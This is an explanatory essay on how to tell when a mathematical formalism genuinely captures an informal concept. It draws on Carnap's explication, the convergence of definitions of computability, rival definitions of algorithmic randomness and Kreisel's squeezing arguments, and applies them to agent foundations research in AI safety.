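# Telling genuine conceptual insight from clever formalism in agent theory

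## What does it mean for a formalism to capture a concept?

Agent theory is the mathematical study of systems that hold beliefs, pursue goals and choose actions. Much of the work starts from an idea people already use loosely, such as agency, optimization, information or having a model of the world. A theorist replaces the idea with a mathematical definition and proves theorems about that definition. The theorems are as certain as any other mathematics, but they may teach us only about the definition and not about agency. Philosophers were arguing over the general form of this problem well before anyone raised it about agents.

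An informal concept is one that people use and partly share before anyone has defined it exactly. Warmth is an example, since people can sort things into warm and cold without a thermometer, and they agree on most cases even though they can't state a rule. A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "warm" includes fresh bread but not snow. A formalism is a set of mathematical definitions, with the theorems about them, that represents some subject. For example, the formalism physics uses for heat assigns every body a temperature and relates that number to pressure and volume through equations.

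Ranking things by temperature usually gives the same order as ranking them by touch. But on a winter morning, a steel railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, even though both are at the same temperature. So something can be colder to the touch without being lower in temperature, and we have to decide whether this mismatch is a defect in the formal concept or a correction of the informal one.

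### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that serves the same purpose better. He described the method most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) divides it into two steps. The theorist first clarifies the old concept informally, by separating the senses of an ambiguous word and listing clear examples of what the concept does and doesn't cover. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, defined truth for sentences and set aside the sense of "true" in "true friend". The theorist then introduces the new concept by explicit rules.

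Carnap judged the new concept by four criteria, and temperature was one of his examples. Similarity requires that people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Temperature meets this criterion because what feels warmer usually has a higher temperature. Exactness requires explicit rules of use, which for temperature come from measuring with a thermometer. Fruitfulness means that the concept appears in many general laws, as temperature does in the gas law, which relates it to pressure and volume. Simplicity matters least and is mainly used to choose between concepts that do about equally well on the other three.

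All four are matters of degree, and similarity is a looser requirement than it sounds. Biologists replaced the everyday concept of fish with one that excludes whales, and Carnap counted this as an improvement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the more recent example of planets. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excluded Pluto. If changes like these are legitimate, capturing a concept cannot mean reproducing its extension exactly. Carnap also concluded that no exact concept is the one correct replacement for an inexact one, and that replacements are only more or less suitable for a purpose.

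That puts a lot of weight on fruitfulness, the criterion most commentators think Carnap cared about most. He explained it as the number of general statements a concept helps to formulate. But he never said how to count them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and any law has endless trivial variations. This is a particular problem in mathematics, where even a pointless definition has infinitely many theorems.

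Carnap's work on confirmation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* recounts, gives a better idea of what a good explication can do. Scientists speak of data "confirming" a hypothesis, and in 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel noticed that a few plausible assumptions about the word lead to the absurd conclusion that every observation confirms every statement. Roughly, if a hypothesis implies some observation E, then E seems to confirm it, and whatever confirms a hypothesis also seems to confirm everything that follows from it. Now take any statement X. "E and X" implies E, so E confirms "E and X". X follows from "E and X", so E also confirms X.

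Carnap's way out was to write down, in terms of probability, two things that scientists might mean:

- E confirms H absolutely when P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds some fixed threshold.
- E confirms H incrementally when P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H without E.

Suppose a woman holds one ticket in a lottery of a thousand and learns that the winner is among ten tickets, hers included. Her chance of winning has risen from 0.001 to 0.1, so the news incrementally confirms that she will win, though it is still improbable. The remark about implied observations is true of incremental confirmation (as long as E was not already certain), the remark about consequences is true of absolute confirmation, and neither notion obeys both rules. Besides making the word more precise, the formal definitions showed that the paradox came from confusing the two notions.

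### Strawson's objection

In 1963, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication does not address philosophical problems. He argued that giving an exact scientific concept to someone puzzled by an ordinary one answers a different question. Doing so, he wrote, is "to change the subject", and he compared it to handing a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

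Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. There is no reason to side with either of them, and nothing can be both warm and cold, so the plate seems to be neither. If we replace warmth with temperature, the argument fails, because a thermometer can show that one of them is mistaken. But the puzzle was about warmth, and the replacement doesn't explain why the original argument looked sound. Strawson allowed that a theorist might keep the formal concept very close to the ordinary one. In that case, he thought, the useful part is the theorist's account of where the two concepts agree and differ, and the formal construction is only an aid.

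Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices, of evading the proper use of a pocketknife. Carnap also held that many of the old puzzles came from vague wording, so their disappearance was no loss. Maher's *Explication Defended* (2007) sides with Carnap but finds this reply inadequate, because Strawson's puzzled person is asking about ordinary language itself, while the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives.

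Maher offers a more modest reply. Proving or refuting a precise formal counterpart of an ordinary sentence can help us judge whether the sentence is true, though it does not settle the question. Trying to write the formal version may expose an ambiguity in the original. If the formal and informal concepts have matched well elsewhere, that is some reason to expect them to match here. The theorist can also translate the proof back into ordinary words and check whether the argument is still convincing.

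Maher's test case is the philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that an example of something both F and G, such as a black raven, makes "All F are G" more probable. Formalizing the claim showed that Nicod had said nothing about background evidence. Maher proved the formal version false when there is no background evidence, then argued separately, by retelling the proof in everyday terms, that the ordinary claim is false too. Pinder observes that this procedure uses both concepts side by side, so it is compatible with Strawson's complaint, which was about replacing the informal concept with the formal one. That seems right, and keeping the informal concept to check against is a workable rule for formal theories in general.

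The argument that a formal definition matches the original concept is the easiest part to leave out. A stipulated definition only sets what a new term means, so it cannot be wrong, but it also cannot answer a question asked in the old term. Definitional fiat is the attempt to get an answer anyway by declaring that a word means what the theorem is about. If a theorist defines "agent" as anything whose choices maximize some numerical score, then "all agents maximize a score" is true by definition, but this does not show whether people or companies maximize one.

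The opposite error comes from too much attention to the informal concept. Going back and forth between a definition and cases is normal practice. Sereni (2024), in *Definitions and Mathematical Knowledge*, describes stating some conditions, finding that they leave out cases they should cover or let in cases they shouldn't, and adjusting them. This becomes intuition-fitting when the theorist adjusts the definition case by case until it gives the expected verdicts, with no independent reason for the changes. Suppose someone wants temperature to agree with touch. They exempt metal after touching the steel railing, then exempt ceramic after stepping on a tiled floor. The definition now gives the right verdict on everything tried so far but doesn't help with marble. Someone who notices that steel and tile draw heat out of the hand faster than wood does has one reason for both exemptions and can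 also predict how marble will feel.

### Why agent theory is exposed

Agent foundations is the research tradition in AI safety that studies agent theory to understand advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a research agenda under that name in 2014. One of the agenda's main topics is how to characterize a reasoner that is smaller than the world it reasons about, is part of that world with no sharp boundary around it, and has to reason about itself.

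Researchers in this tradition aim to replace muddled questions about a subject with clear ones, and do not expect their theorems to be blueprints for safe machines. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), written mostly in the voice of the researcher Nate Soares, calls this aim deconfusion. Soares describes it as being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old asks how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides, and the best mathematicians of 1700 had no clearer answers. After Georg Cantor and others supplied coherent concepts, an ordinary student could think clearly about infinity.

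In AI, he says, it is still unclear what it means for a system to reason about the real world. Some of the dangers begin only when a system does this. A program that plays Go reasons about a board, and nobody expects it to take over the world. The difference cannot be having true beliefs, because a hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is reasoning about the real world and the Go program is not. Anyone who wrote down a formula for "contains a model of the world" today would be trying to make this distinction exact before understanding it.

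In physics, a bad definition of temperature would have produced wrong answers about gases and steam engines. Agent foundations has few such checks. Altair (2025), a researcher in the field, says in *Agent foundations* that its members are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones, and that it is hard even to think how experiments would be relevant. One reason Altair gives is that the powerful agents in question did not exist yet, and existing AI models did not display the phenomenon. The other is that people who have spent decades among agents already have the information they need and lack only an understanding of it. Altair takes as a model Alan Turing's 1936 work on what machines can compute, which, as far as Altair can tell, did not depend on experiments.

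A long comment beneath the essay argues against both reasons. The commenter says that we can already study humans and current AI systems, and that a theory that explains neither gives us no reason to trust it about later machines. The commenter also suspects that computation happened to formalize unusually well and that most intuitive ideas do not. Another reader responded by listing concepts that came first from thinking, including Galileo's instantaneous velocity and information theory. The commenter replied that people later used experiments to decide which such ideas to keep. That reply is fair for velocity but weaker for computability, where the decisive evidence was largely mathematical. Neither side disputes that agent foundations researchers run few experiments. A wrong definition could therefore last for years while people prove theorems about it.

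According to *Deconfusion*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, people in the field have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but have not yet managed to define them. This makes a candidate that only half fits very welcome, which adds to the risk of overlooking what it omits. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, tsvibt (2023) gives the example of corrigibility, the property of an AI that regards itself as possibly flawed and wants its makers to correct it. The leading technical concept of what an agent values is the utility function, which assigns a score to each state of the world. It captures some, but not all, of what the intuitive idea of corrigibility requires. A researcher can keep using the vague idea, drop it, or adopt the partial formalization, but according to tsvibt, people who adopt it stop keeping track of what they left out.

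Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, describes two traps in formalizing a concept. One is to rush from a muddy discussion to an ad hoc definition and then study it. A definition is ad hoc if the reasons given for it would support many other formulas equally well. The researcher is so relieved to be back in mathematics that they forget to check whether the formula fits the idea. Shimi says he did this himself with goal-directedness until another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, pointed it out. Wentworth then wrote a general argument against ad hoc definitions.

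The other mistake is to judge the result as a pure mathematician would, by its sophistication, elegance and generality. Shimi argues that all three standards mislead. Sophisticated machinery is rarely necessary, since most of the successful definitions he knows need only graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry and analysis. Elegance is welcome, but an elegant model that omits a crucial detail is incomplete. Extending a definition to exotic spaces has no merit when only ordinary ones will ever come up. He adds that readers trained in philosophy or social science probably need the opposite advice, and should formalize more.

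In the discussion of Shimi's essay, Wentworth suggested formalizing a concept for one application first, because the important constraints are easier to see in context, then carrying the result over to other applications and trying to unify them. He compares this to triangulation and generally doesn't expect a good definition from fewer than three use-cases. He picks cases that feel as different from one another as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. Three is a rule of thumb, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A quantity that accounts for the expansion of mercury in a tube, the pressure in a sealed flask and the direction of heat flow between two bodies is much harder to find by luck than one fitted to mercury alone.

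People who defend a formal definition tend to appeal to one of a few signs of success. Convergence means that definitions proposed on different grounds pick out the same things. A squeezing argument places an informal concept between two exact ones and proves that those two coincide. A uniqueness theorem proves that only one formula, or one family of formulas, satisfies a stated list of axioms. Fruitfulness, in a stricter sense than Carnap's count of laws, is a definition's ability to solve problems beyond those it was made for. Some theorists also give weight to elegance, where a great deal follows from very little.

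The recognized ways a formalism can fail to capture a concept include definitional fiat, which makes a claim true through the choice of definitions. Intuition-fitting produces a formalism that matches our intuitions about familiar cases but gives no guidance on new ones. A vacuous result is a true theorem that rules nothing out, because every system satisfies its conclusion. Researchers can also keep developing a formalism for its mathematical interest long after it has stopped bearing on the original problem.

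## Does agreement between independent definitions show that a concept has been captured?

People trust agreement between independent definitions mostly because of one episode. In 1936 logicians had three very different exact definitions of calculation by rote, and they proved that all three cover the same functions. People who hope for a mathematics of agency often have this success in mind. Altair, for example, takes Turing's work as a model.

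### Three definitions of calculation

The informal concept was an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an effective method has a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in finitely many steps, and a person can carry it out with only pencil and paper and without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication qualifies, but searching for an elegant proof does not.

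For a long time nobody needed more precision than this, because producing an effective method for a problem is enough to show that one exists. But in 1928 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for an effective method that would determine whether any given formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently concluded that there is none. Their conclusion covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so it required a definition of "effective method".

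Church used lambda-definability, which he had developed with his student Stephen Kleene. In this system everything is a function, and one calculates by substituting arguments into functions until no substitutions are left to make. The number three, for example, is a function that applies any given operation three times. To add two and three, one writes an expression that applies the operation three times and then twice more, and repeated substitution turns it into the function for five.

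Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand called a function recursive if each of its values can be derived from some finite set of equations. For addition, the equations x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 are enough. Applying the second equation twice turns 2 + 2 into ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1, and the first then reduces this to (2 + 1) + 1, or 4.

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that does the work of a "computer", which then meant a clerk who did calculations for a living. The machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a finite set of symbols and a finite number of internal states. At each step it scans one square, and a fixed table determines, from the symbol there and the current state, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

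Church and Kleene proved that the lambda-definable functions are exactly the recursive ones. Turing heard of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper and quickly proved that his machines compute the same functions. Proofs of this kind work by simulation. To simulate the lambda calculus, one describes a machine that carries out lambda substitutions symbol by symbol on its tape. To simulate a machine, one writes its tape and state as a lambda expression and finds another expression that performs a single step. Later formalisms define the same functions, among them Emil Post's rules for rewriting strings of symbols, Andrei Markov's algorithms and, in 1963, the register machine, which resembles a simple processor.

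The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that every function with an effective method is Turing-computable. The converse is easy to show, because a Turing machine's table is a list of instructions that a person could follow.

### What persuaded the logicians

Church proposed to define an effectively calculable function as a recursive one, or equivalently a lambda-definable one. Post objected in the same year that this was a working hypothesis, and that to mask it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". He was accusing Church of what the previous section called definitional fiat. If "effectively calculable" means "recursive" by definition, then Church's negative answer to Hilbert's question is a theorem about recursive functions, which Hilbert had not asked about.

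Gödel resisted too, although the recursive functions were partly his own invention. Church wrote to Kleene in November 1935 that Gödel regarded the use of lambda-definability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Kleene had the impression that Gödel accepted Church's thesis only after Turing's formulation appeared. Gödel later called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt". Church, reviewing Turing's paper in 1937, granted that the match between Turing's definition and the ordinary notion is "evident immediately".

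Turing had supplied an argument about the clerk, whose paper could just as well be a one-dimensional strip of squares. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols and see only a limited number of squares at once. To see more, the clerk has to look again, and each new square lies within a fixed distance of one already in view. Any change to several squares can be split into changes to one square at a time. What the clerk does next depends only on the symbols in view and a "state of mind", and only finitely many states of mind matter. For readers uneasy about counting states of mind, Turing noted that configurations of symbols could replace them. If a clerk satisfies these conditions, one of Turing's machines can do everything the clerk does.

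A critic of the argument has to say which of these premises is false. Some logicians have since tried to turn the argument into a proof. Agreement between several formulas gives a critic much less to dispute, but is also less convincing to a doubter.

Gödel nevertheless thought the agreement important. In 1946 he said that Turing's concept mattered largely because it gave, for the first time, "an absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", one that does not depend on the formalism chosen. Provability does depend on the formalism, since a statement may be provable from one set of axioms and not from another.

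Gödel's two reactions are compatible. The agreement showed that the class of functions did not depend on anyone's choice of notation, and Turing's analysis gave a reason to think these were the functions a clerk can calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts the agreement among the main evidence for the thesis but gives Turing's arguments the most prominence. It also notes that Kleene, who published one of the fullest surveys of the evidence in 1952, did not share the common view that agreement was especially strong evidence. Gödel and Church seem to have been persuaded mainly by Turing's analysis.

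### How much agreement is worth

A small calculation, with invented figures, shows what the weight of an agreement depends on. Two theorists define the same informal concept, and their definitions turn out to be equivalent. Suppose that beforehand an observer gives a probability of 0.3 that there is a real concept here and that the theorists have found it. In that case the chance that they agree is 0.9. If they have not found one, there are many ways to go wrong, and people who started from different places will rarely go wrong in the same way, so the chance of agreement is 0.2. Bayes' rule then gives

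0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

Now suppose that the theorists had the same teacher and adopted the same simplifying assumption. They would probably agree even if they were both wrong, so the probability of agreement in that case rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the result is 0.27 / 0.83, or about 0.33. The agreement has hardly changed the observer's mind. It multiplies the odds by only 1.125, compared with 4.5 when the theorists are independent, so it would take thirteen such agreements to count for as much as one between independent theorists.

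Two definitions of what can be calculated agree with each other, but both are wrong. The first covers the primitive recursive functions, which are built from equations like those for addition, where the value at y + 1 comes from the value at y. The second covers the functions computed by programs in a simple language that can copy a number, add one to it, and repeat a block of instructions a number of times fixed before the repetition starts. One definition looks like algebra and the other like software, but they yield exactly the same functions, including multiplication, powers and tests for prime numbers.

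The class is still too small. Suppose we put all the programs that take one number as input into a numbered list, and let g(n) be one more than the output of program n on input n. A patient clerk could calculate g, because every program in this language eventually stops. But no program on the list calculates g. If program k did, its output on input k would be one greater than itself. Both definitions assume that the length of every repetition is known in advance, so comparing them would not reveal the assumption. The same argument fails against Turing's machines because some of them run forever and no effective method can tell which, so a clerk following the recipe for g might never get an answer.

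Logicians reject primitive recursion as a definition of effective calculation because it leaves out a function that the clerk can calculate, not because it disagrees with the other definitions. The example also bears on a worry about the evidence from 1936, that every serious attempt at a definition has led to the same class perhaps because logicians only call an attempt serious when it does.

The 1936 definitions of computability were not all equally independent. Kleene was Church's student, so the match between lambda-definability and recursiveness is less surprising than the match with Turing's definition, which he reached separately by thinking about how a person calculates with paper and pencil. Any claim of convergence should be discounted for shared background in this way, whether it concerns causal graphs and potential outcomes, two formalisms for cause and effect, or definitions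 of agency by people who all learned decision theory first.

### The case of randomness

Fifty tosses of a fair coin might produce an irregular sequence or strictly alternating heads and tails. Most people would call only the irregular sequence random, but Zaffora Blando (2015) points out in *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales* that probability theory assigns both the same probability, 2⁻⁵⁰. The field of algorithmic randomness uses the theory of computation to define which individual sequences are random. It deals mostly with infinite sequences. Some researchers in the field have hoped for a counterpart to the Church-Turing thesis.

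Hirschfeldt (2009), in *Algorithmic Randomness*, names the three main approaches to defining randomness after the statistician, the coder and the gambler. A sequence of coin tosses in which every even-numbered toss is heads and the others are irregular can illustrate all three.

- **The statistician.** Per Martin-Löf proposed in 1966 that a sequence is random if it passes every statistical test of a certain kind. A test is a series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, which a program can list, where Uᵢ has probability at most 2⁻ⁱ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to all the sets. Here Uᵢ can be the set of sequences whose first i even-numbered tosses are heads, and the sample sequence fails.
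- **The coder.** A sequence is random if programs cannot compress its beginnings. More exactly, there must be some constant c such that the shortest program for the first n symbols always has length at least n − c. The sample sequence is compressible, because a program can store the odd-numbered tosses and fill in the heads, which takes only about n/2 symbols.
- **The gambler.** A sequence is random if no computer-aided betting strategy makes unlimited money on it at fair odds. Fair odds mean that the gambler's capital before a toss equals the average of what it would be after heads and after tails. Someone who bets everything on heads at each even-numbered toss, and sits out the others, doubles their money every second toss.

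These three definitions pick out the same sequences. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that the incompressible sequences are exactly those that pass all of Martin-Löf's tests. Schnorr proved the same of the sequences on which no betting strategy succeeds, counting only strategies whose capital a program can approximate from below. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2019) describes how the proof about compression turns a method of compressing a sequence into a test that the sequence fails, and a failed test into a machine that compresses the sequence.

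The definitions matched only after one of them was changed. Martin-Löf had tried the most obvious measure of compressibility and found that every infinite sequence has infinitely many beginnings that can be compressed by at least log n symbols, where n is the length of the beginning. The theorem holds for a modified measure, which counts only programs from a set in which no program is the beginning of another. Levin and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure independently, so it was more than a fix for this problem. But definitions that match after one has been changed are weaker evidence than definitions that match at the first attempt.

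Several writers have concluded that a sequence is intuitively random if and only if it is Martin-Löf random. Schnorr disagreed, although his own theorems are a large part of the case for this. He asked why a program should be able to approximate a gambler's capital from below but not from above. He also objected that winnings might grow too slowly for anyone using computable methods to notice. He therefore counted a sequence as non-random only if some computable strategy wins on it at a rate that a program can certify. Fewer strategies can disqualify a sequence under this definition, called Schnorr randomness, so more sequences count as random.

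Schnorr randomness and the still weaker Kurtz randomness each have their own equivalent definitions in terms of tests, bets and compression. Zaffora Blando's main objection to the argument from agreement is that most of the competing notions are by now "similarly robust". She suspects that Martin-Löf's version gained its standing partly because it was the first to have all three characterizations. Franklin and Porter remark that one can reasonably deny that Kurtz randomness is a proper notion of randomness at all. If even such a doubtful notion has three agreeing definitions, agreement must be fairly likely whether or not a definition has captured randomness, so this case is closer to the 0.33 of the invented example than to the 0.66.

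Intuition does not settle the matter either. Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein argued in 2008 that Martin-Löf's definition lets in too much. Some Martin-Löf random sequences are decidable in the limit, meaning a program can guess each symbol and settle on the right one after finitely many revisions. They preferred a stricter notion, weak 2-randomness, which excludes such sequences, and supported it with a game. A computer sees a sequence, the sequence disappears, and then symbols appear one at a time while the computer keeps guessing whether this is the same sequence. A program recognizes a sequence if it answers yes infinitely often for that sequence and for hardly any others. The weakly 2-random sequences are exactly those that no program can recognize. But Osherson and Weinstein also proved that if the program must eventually answer yes and never change its answer again, the unrecognizable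 sequences are exactly the Kurtz random ones. A small change in the rules of one appealing game thus leads to a notion stricter than Martin-Löf's or to one looser.

Zaffora Blando also compares the notions on six properties that the mathematician Jason Rute collected as desirable. One is that a computable transformation that preserves probabilities should never turn a random sequence into a non-random one. Another is that every random sequence such a transformation produces should be obtainable from a random one. Martin-Löf randomness has all six properties. Schnorr randomness lacks the second property described here but does nearly as well overall, and she concludes that several notions are legitimate. A defender of Martin-Löf could fairly answer that having all six is better, but that answer relies on the list of properties, not on the agreement between the three definitions.

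Christopher Porter, a co-author of the survey, argues in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016) that we should judge a definition of randomness by whether it captures a notion of "almost everywhere typicality", not by whether it captures the intuitive conception. Many theorems hold with probability one. For example, the share of heads approaches one half in almost every infinite sequence of fair coin tosses. A definition of randomness can identify the sequences for which such a theorem is sure to hold.

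Different theorems identify different sequences as random. *On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory* (2018) surveys results in which classical convergence theorems characterize Martin-Löf randomness, Schnorr randomness and a notion between them. It also traces Schnorr randomness to the work of L. E. J. Brouwer and Errett Bishop, who wanted mathematical proofs to supply explicit constructions, so there is also agreement in favour of this rival to Martin-Löf randomness. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) suggests regarding the various notions more as different kinds of probability-one event than as competing analyses of one idea.

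In his later paper *The Equivalence of Definitions of Algorithmic Randomness* (2021), Porter concludes that the equivalence of definitions with different meanings is not evidence that they capture the intuitive conception of randomness. He instead treats the equivalences as instances of what he calls schematic equivalence, which gives the many definitions a conceptual unity. The cases above suggest that this unity might come from the standard ways of turning a test into a code or a bet. These work, with suitable changes, at several levels of computing power, so each level has its own set of equivalent definitions.

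Porter's conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the agreement does show that Martin-Löf randomness is not a quirk of one formalism. But agreement gives no reason to prefer one notion over another when each has several matching definitions. Computability had rivals of this kind too, such as the primitive recursive functions. People's judgments about rote calculation were sharp enough to show that this class was too small, but their judgments about which infinite sequences are random have not been sharp enough to rule out either Schnorr's definition or Martin-Löf's.

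### Is computability a poor guide to agency?

Altair compares agent foundations with computer science because computation does not depend on what a computer is made of, so people who had the right definition no longer needed to check it against reality. The commenter on *Agent foundations* who thought computation might be "a one-off" objects that the comparison already assumes agency formalizes nicely too. The comment draws on the AI researcher Conor Leahy, who agrees that people discovered a deep equivalence in computation but doubts that a word like "metaphilosophy" (the study of how to do philosophy) refers to anything coherent.

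One reader, aysja, replied that most experiments also come to nothing, and that a low success rate is little guide to how valuable the successes were. This is a reason to attempt a theory of agency, but it does not show that agency resembles computation. Another reader, Mateusz Bagiński, addressed that question more directly. He thinks agency might belong with either computation or complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to simulate or observe much of the behaviour. In his view nobody knows yet which, and that seems the most defensible position.

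Altair doubts that Archimedes could have discovered the theory of computability, even though Archimedes lived among people who could calculate. He says one needs experiences that direct the mind to the right concepts, such as the concept of a computing machine. His own example is therefore in tension with his confidence that people who have lived among agents for decades already have the information they need.

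Turing's purpose also determined in advance what his definition had to cover. Two readers corrected Altair's claim that Turing was trying to understand computation in order to build better computers, and one recalled from a biography that Turing had designed the theory to solve Hilbert's problem. That problem required a definition covering every method a clerk could follow, because any omission would have made Turing's negative answer worthless. Agency has no obvious counterpart to Hilbert's problem, so it is harder to say when a definition has left something out.

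No one in the exchange cites a proof that independently proposed definitions of agency coincide. Altair wrote in 2025, after more than three years of work, that he did not yet have a theory definite enough to check. Jon Garcia, another reader, thinks of agents as systems that keep their internal state within viable limits and can also represent goals and act on them. A chess program pursues a goal but does not regulate its internal state in this way, so his definition excludes it. A definition in terms of goals and choices alone would include it, so the two definitions are not equivalent. Before anyone could prove a convergence theorem about agency, they would need a reason to reject one of these verdicts that is as good as the reason the function g gives for rejecting primitive recursion.

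## Can it be proved that a formal definition matches an informal idea?

The two definitions that yield the primitive recursive functions agree with each other, yet both leave out something a clerk can calculate. The logician Georg Kreisel asked whether all the accepted definitions of computability might share such a gap: "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" (quoted in Dershowitz and Gurevich, *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, 2008). The definitions' agreement cannot exclude such an error, because it shows only that they match each other. In the 1960s Kreisel described an argument that, if it succeeds, proves that an exact definition covers the same things as the informal idea. Philosophers now call it a squeezing argument, a name that Hartry Field apparently coined, according to *From foundations to applications* (2026).

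### Two bounds and a theorem

The philosopher Peter Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out the general pattern. Take an informal concept I.

1. Find an exactly defined concept S that is sufficient for I, so that anything that is S is certainly I.
2. Find an exactly defined concept N that is necessary for I, so that anything that is I is certainly N.
3. Prove that anything that is N is also S.

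The first two steps establish that whatever is S is I, and whatever is I is N. The theorem adds that whatever is N is S. All three concepts therefore apply to exactly the same things, although nobody has written down a definition of I.

Bounds alone are easy to find. Any man over seven feet is tall, and any tall man is over five feet, so "tall" lies between two exact concepts. But the theorem would have to state that every man over five feet is also over seven feet, which is false. If we move the bounds closer together, people start to disagree about one of them, somewhere around five foot eleven, before the two meet. A squeeze needs bounds that everyone accepts and that look different but turn out to cover the same things.

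### Kreisel's example

Kreisel's best-known example is logical validity. Suppose someone argues that some doctors are pianists and some pianists are children, so some doctors are children. To test the argument's form, we keep "some" and "are" and reinterpret the other words. Let "doctor" mean an even number, "pianist" a multiple of three and "child" an odd number. Six is an even multiple of three, nine is an odd one, and no number is both even and odd. The premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is not valid. An argument is valid in virtue of its form if no reinterpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false, whatever objects we take the world to contain.

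That explanation is still informal because it doesn't say which collections of objects we may use. Mathematicians disagree about how large infinite collections can be, and an argument might conceivably fail only in some enormous one.

Smith's version of the squeeze covers arguments in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". An argument meets condition S if it has a proof in a standard system of rules. Each rule preserves truth under every reinterpretation, and so does any chain of rules, so an argument that meets S is valid. An argument meets condition N if it has no countermodel in the natural numbers, meaning that no reinterpretation like the one about even and odd numbers makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Every valid argument meets N, because a single countermodel would show that it was invalid.

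Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows that the two bounds coincide, even though one concerns finite strings of symbols that obey rules and the other concerns infinitely many ways of reading a sentence as a statement about numbers. The usual proof starts from an argument that has no proof in the system, which means that no contradiction follows from its premises together with the denial of its conclusion. It then goes through all the sentences of the language one by one and adds to these starting sentences each one that creates no contradiction. Whenever the growing list implies that something of a certain kind exists, the proof adds a name for an example. The finished list completely describes a world whose objects are the names. Since we can number the names, this world gives a countermodel in the natural numbers. An argument without such a countermodel must therefore have a proof.

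So the size of the collection makes no difference, because an argument that fails in some enormous collection also fails in the natural numbers. This holds only for first-order logic. Second-order logic, which also generalizes over properties, has no proof system that captures all its valid arguments, so the bounds do not meet.

One might still doubt the completeness theorem, which closes the gap. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, report Kreisel's remark that the argument would be less conclusive if the theorem depended on exotic assumptions about infinite sets. Logicians later showed that it requires little. Given a weak theory of arithmetic, it is equivalent to the principle that every infinite tree whose branches split at most two ways has an infinite path.

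Kreisel's general method, which he called informal rigour, is to analyse an intuitive notion as precisely as possible, drop its doubtful properties, and use the evident ones to answer questions that would otherwise stay open. He compared the result to a "philosophical proof". Carnap had held that no exact concept is the one correct replacement for an inexact one. If Kreisel's squeezing argument about validity works, only one extension is correct for that notion, although different exact definitions can still share that extension.

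### Which informal idea does a squeeze settle?

Field describes Kreisel's argument as a result about the intuitive notion of validity. Smith replies that there is no intuitive notion of validity definite enough for a squeezing argument. People have conflicting intuitions about whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid, because the premise can't be true and the conclusion false, but the argument seems to depend on chemistry. Their intuitions also conflict about whether every statement, however irrelevant, follows from a contradiction. Smith thinks such questions have no determinate answers.

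He distinguishes three levels:

- **Raw intuitions.** People have examples of good and bad arguments and a jumble of ideas about what makes them so.
- **A sharpened but informal idea.** An argument is valid if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false.
- **An exact definition.** Examples are having a proof in a particular system and preserving truth in every model that set theory provides.

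Under the sharpened idea, the argument about water is not valid, because "water" and "H₂O" are among the words we may reinterpret, and everything follows from a contradiction, because no reinterpretation makes a contradiction true. But a relevance logician, who requires the premises to bear on the conclusion, would sharpen the raw intuitions differently, and no theorem shows that this is a mistake. The squeezing argument connects only the sharpened idea to the exact one. It shows that the sharpened idea, though it still looks vague, already has a definite extension.

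Kreisel's writings partly support this reading. Dean and Kurokawa find that he was interested in validity as mathematicians had used it since the nineteenth century, and that he said little about everyday reasoning. But he did not think he had made the notion more precise. He wrote that proving how his informal notion relates to the exact ones adds to our knowledge of it, but does not mean it "was vague before".

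The philosopher Stephen Read observes, in a remark Dean and Kurokawa also quote, that anyone who trusts the rules of their own logic and has a completeness proof for it can run the same squeezing argument, whether the logic is classical, intuitionistic or relevant. Each will conclude that their exact definition matches validity, which favours Smith. Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, infer that squeezing arguments do not single out one informal notion of validity. Bezerra (2025) adds that if Kreisel's method works, each specific philosophical interpretation corresponds to exactly one logic. Both claims fit Smith's account, in which the sharpening determines the result.

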